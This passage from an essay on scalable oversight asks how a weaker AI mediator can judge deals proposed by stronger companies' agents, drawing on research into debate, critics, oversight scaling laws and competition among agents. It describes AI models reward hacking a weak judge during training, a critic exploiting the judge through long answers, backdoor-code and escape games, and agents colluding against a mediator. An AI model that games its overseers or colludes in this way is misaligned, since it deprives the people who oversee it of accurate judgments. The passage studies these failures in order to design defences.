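4. They repeat the process on that part until they reach a question that a human can judge directly.

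Alice gets an initial reward that depends on how far Bob's first estimate agrees with her claim. After that, she earns points only by correctly identifying errors in his estimates. Suppose she has hidden one flaw among ten parts, and neither of them knows which part it is in. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, so his estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point.

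An honest Bob can provably win on average against a dishonest Alice with computing effort comparable to hers. For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every question her argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts do not add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

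Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Overturning her claim would mean overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. But if she claims that none of a contract's 40 clauses is harmful, and splits the claim into 40 parts at once, ρ is 40. A doubt of 2.5% about each clause could make it certain that one of them is harmful.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it cannot tell them from false ones. This is a reasonable way to protect people, but it would block some harmless contracts. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from a wrong definition of stability. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since proved, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, that no protocol using humans only to answer questions can outperform their own newer one on this class of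 problems.

In this theory the judge can be weak, but Bob cannot be much weaker than Alice. Since both companies want the night contract, the city would have to supply the opponent, perhaps by paying for occasional use of a strong model. It would also have to monitor what that model disclosed, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters can reveal information they should not.

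### Tests of debate with weaker judges

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weak judges when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Other work that year found no consistent benefit when everyone saw the same material.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain the difference. In its tests, a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Sometimes the strong model only defended its answer. At other times, a second copy of it acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone and how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

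| Strong model | Judge | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In three pairings, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with a critic than without one. These included the pairing with the largest gap, where the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight. The critic failed to help in the last two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them.

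Further exchanges after the critic's opening statement made no measurable difference, so the city might need only one good critique of each contract. However, five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether the result holds when no program can check the answer.

Debate also helps people, though not by much. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific topics. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before but only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy.

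Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72% to 48%. A mediator as weak as Gemma might therefore do better without seeing the arguments.

The kind of evidence seems to matter too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 trials. The judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, although the sample was small. For the delivery street, this favours using noise readings and lorry counts over arguments about what counts as a residential area.

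Weak judges may find cooperation easier to follow than argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), strong models worked through their disagreement together. This beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate for stronger judges. The format would be dangerous for the night contract if only the companies' agents took part, because they would quickly agree that the contract was harmless.

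### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen system gets stronger. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. These are Elo ratings, like those in chess. If a guard has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the guard's expected chance of winning is

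1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An opponent rated 400 points higher should therefore beat the guard ten times out of eleven. But general ability may not translate directly into skill at a particular task, so Engels and colleagues had models play each other at four games and rated every model separately as a guard and as an opponent. They fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability, and used them to estimate how often the guard would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was rated 400 points higher.

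| Game | What the guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find and vote out one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much safer than the others, but a judge would succeed half the time by tossing a coin. The estimates also assume the best possible use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. A mediator facing the companies' agents alone would do no better, and perhaps worse.

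The gap in ability matters more in some games than in others. In Debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters did not win more often, presumably because their opponents were equally strong. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Stronger attackers were no better at hiding working backdoors.

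Agents that meet the same mediator every month can also learn its weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems by rewarding it whenever Flash-Lite, a weaker model that stayed unchanged, approved its answers. As training went on, Flash-Lite approved more answers while fewer of them were right, because the stronger model had learned how to get its approval.

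Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the correct answers determined the reward. An even weaker judge was exploited sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit how much it wrote, in some runs to 150 words. Without such a limit, a critic on the delivery street might persuade a weak mediator to refuse every contract.

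These results apply only partly to bargaining. The test questions had right answers, whereas people can reasonably disagree about how much noise is too much. The debaters had opposing goals or roles, but agents that both want a contract have a reason to cooperate against the judge, a danger Engels and colleagues acknowledge. None of the tests let an agent replace a rejected answer with another, or threaten the judge with the consequences of refusing. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a mediator would achieve. The finding that an able critic can help a much weaker judge is more likely to apply, because it depends less on the subject of the dispute.

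### Rivalry between the agents

If the city cannot afford a strong critic, competition among the agents might provide one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares her goals. In the paper's example, rival drug companies each sponsor a model that advises a doctor. Each model's goals are the patient's recovery and sales of its sponsor's drug. Because one company's sale is another's loss, the biases cancel out and the average of the models' goals is the same as the doctor's.

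Let u(a, y) be the person's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff of agent i. Collina and colleagues require that, for every action and every set of facts,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights w cannot be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. In other words, some weighted mixture of the agents' interests must come close to the person's own.

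If this holds, and a single honest agent could tell her which action is best, then in every Nash equilibrium her payoff is within 2ε of what a perfectly loyal agent would get her. The argument is simplest when ε is zero. Suppose she is doing worse than she would with a loyal agent. Any agent could switch to telling her the whole truth, and she would then choose the best action, whichever agent told her. Her payoff would rise, and so would the weighted total of the agents' payoffs. At least one agent would therefore gain by switching, so she could not have been in an equilibrium.

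The night contract fails this condition because both companies gain £5,000 a month while the residents lose £14,000, and no mixture of two gains can produce a loss. With the best possible weights, ε is £7,000, so the theorem guarantees only that the residents will lose no more than £14,000, which is all they have at stake.

A third company could change this. Suppose a haulier that works only in the daytime loses £7,000 a month whenever a competitor gets a night clause, and is otherwise unaffected. Its loss is always half the residents' loss, so a weight of 2 on its payoff satisfies the condition exactly. Its agent would tell the mediator about the clause to avoid this loss, even if it gave no weight to the residents' sleep. But if the haulier also lost money from harmless contracts, it would have a reason to object to them all, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

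Collusion can defeat this protection, because the proof covers only agents that switch strategy on their own. The two companies gain £10,000 between them, so they can offer the haulier £8,000 to keep quiet. The haulier is then £1,000 better off than without the contract, and the companies keep £2,000. The collusion-proof contracts discussed earlier might make such a deal harder.

If the residents' payoff were the plain average of the payoffs of all the companies involved, as in the doctor's example, the companies could not profit from collusion, because anything that hurt the residents would also reduce the companies' total. Few real bargains are likely to meet this condition.

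The theorem also requires the person to draw the right conclusions from what she hears, which a weak mediator may be unable to do. Another version allows her to make some mistakes in choosing, but she must still be able to learn roughly how good each option is.

Collina and colleagues tested whether their condition is realistic by giving a language model 100 variations of the same instructions. The best weighted mixture of the resulting film ratings matched people's average ratings with 71% to 75% less error than any single variation did. This shows that a mixture can cancel out differences between models. It does not help when every agent gains from the same harmful deal, because their biases all favor that deal.

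### Refusing what the mediator cannot check

A weak mediator can refuse every deal it does not understand. Suppose companies propose 100 deals. Ninety are each worth +1 to the people affected, and ten are each worth −20. Approving all 100 would leave people with a total of −110 (90 − 10 × 20), while refusing all 100 would leave them with 0.

Now suppose the mediator can verify that 40 of the good deals are harmless, and refuses the other 60 deals. People gain 40 but lose 50 good deals. They still do much better than with a mediator that approves every deal in which it finds no fault.

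The result also holds when agents try harder. If companies propose 30 harmful deals instead of ten, approving everything leaves people with a net loss of 510, while approving only the 40 verified deals still gains them 40. But the verification has to be accurate, because two harmful deals among the approvals would cancel the whole gain.

The mediator should approve a given deal only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, the point at which the expected gain from approval equals the expected loss. Refusal is therefore not always the right default. If only four deals in 100 were harmful, approving all 100 would produce a gain of 96 and a loss of 80, for a net gain of 16.

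The table applies some of the accuracy rates from the tests above to the original 100 deals. The results are illustrations, because the tests used exam questions and scientific claims instead of contracts. The calculation for the human judges also assumes that they would be as accurate and confident about harmful deals as about good ones.

| Who decides | Good deals approved | Harmful deals approved | Total for people |
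|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 90 | 10 | −110 |
| Haiku questioning Sonnet | 22.5 | 3.2 | −42 |
| People after a debate | 55.2 | 3.9 | −22 |
| Gemini questioning GPT | 66.2 | 3.7 | −8 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People after a debate, approving only when confident | 18.6 | 0.7 | +5 |
| Approve only the 40 verified deals | 40 | 0 | +40 |

Even Gemini, which accepted right answers twice as often as wrong ones, would do slightly worse than a mediator that always refused. The two rows for people come from Carro and colleagues, who pooled the results of several debate formats. Judges were right 61.3% of the time overall. In 27.6% of cases they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and in those cases they were right 75% of the time. Acting only on these high-confidence verdicts would turn a loss of 22 into a small gain.

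Some of the 50 lost deals might be recovered, because companies with harmless deals have a reason to resubmit them in a form the mediator can check. If 30 were recovered this way, people's gain would rise from 40 to 70. In the meantime, frequent refusals give companies a stronger reason to bypass the mediator or lobby for its abolition.

These calculations assume that refusing a deal leaves people where they were. The companies may be able to make refusal harmful, for instance if the supermarket threatens to close its local shop. Suppose each refusal leaves people worse off by 2. Approving only the 40 verified deals then yields 40 − 60 × 2 = −80, which is still better than the −110 from approving everything. If each refusal leaves people worse off by more than 2.5, approving everything does less harm. But if companies know the mediator will give in at that point, they have a reason to make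 their threats worse.

### Which deals a weaker mediator can handle

The city can reduce the harm from a mediator's mistakes instead of making the mediator smarter. If limiting contracts to one month cut people's loss from each harmful deal from 20 to 5, approving every deal would yield 90 − 50 = +40. This matches the result of approving only verified deals, without losing any good ones. It works only if the harm shows within the month and stops when the contract ends.

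The table applies the same reasoning to other kinds of deal.

| Deal | Best evidence | Who would object to harm | Is a weaker mediator enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries on a standard form | Timetables, lorry counts and noise readings | The residents | Yes, if the street stays quiet when the mediator refuses |
| A contest between rival hauliers | What each firm knows about the others' plans | A firm that loses whenever the residents do | Probably, if the firms cannot pay each other to keep quiet |
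| A 40-page contract with unusual terms | Arguments about what the clauses allow | A critic that the city provides | Only if the critic is about as capable as the companies' agents |
| An agreement among all sellers to raise prices | Prices that look like ordinary ones | None of the sellers | No |
| The supply of a medicine with only one maker | The maker's own figures | Patients who cannot check those figures | No, because refusal would harm the patients |

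In the last two cases, a weaker mediator has no reliable way to check the deal and no capable ally. A veto would not help much, because sellers can raise prices without the mediator's consent and the patients need the medicine. People in that position would need an agent about as capable as the companies' own, or a law that limits what the companies may do regardless of what their agents agree to.
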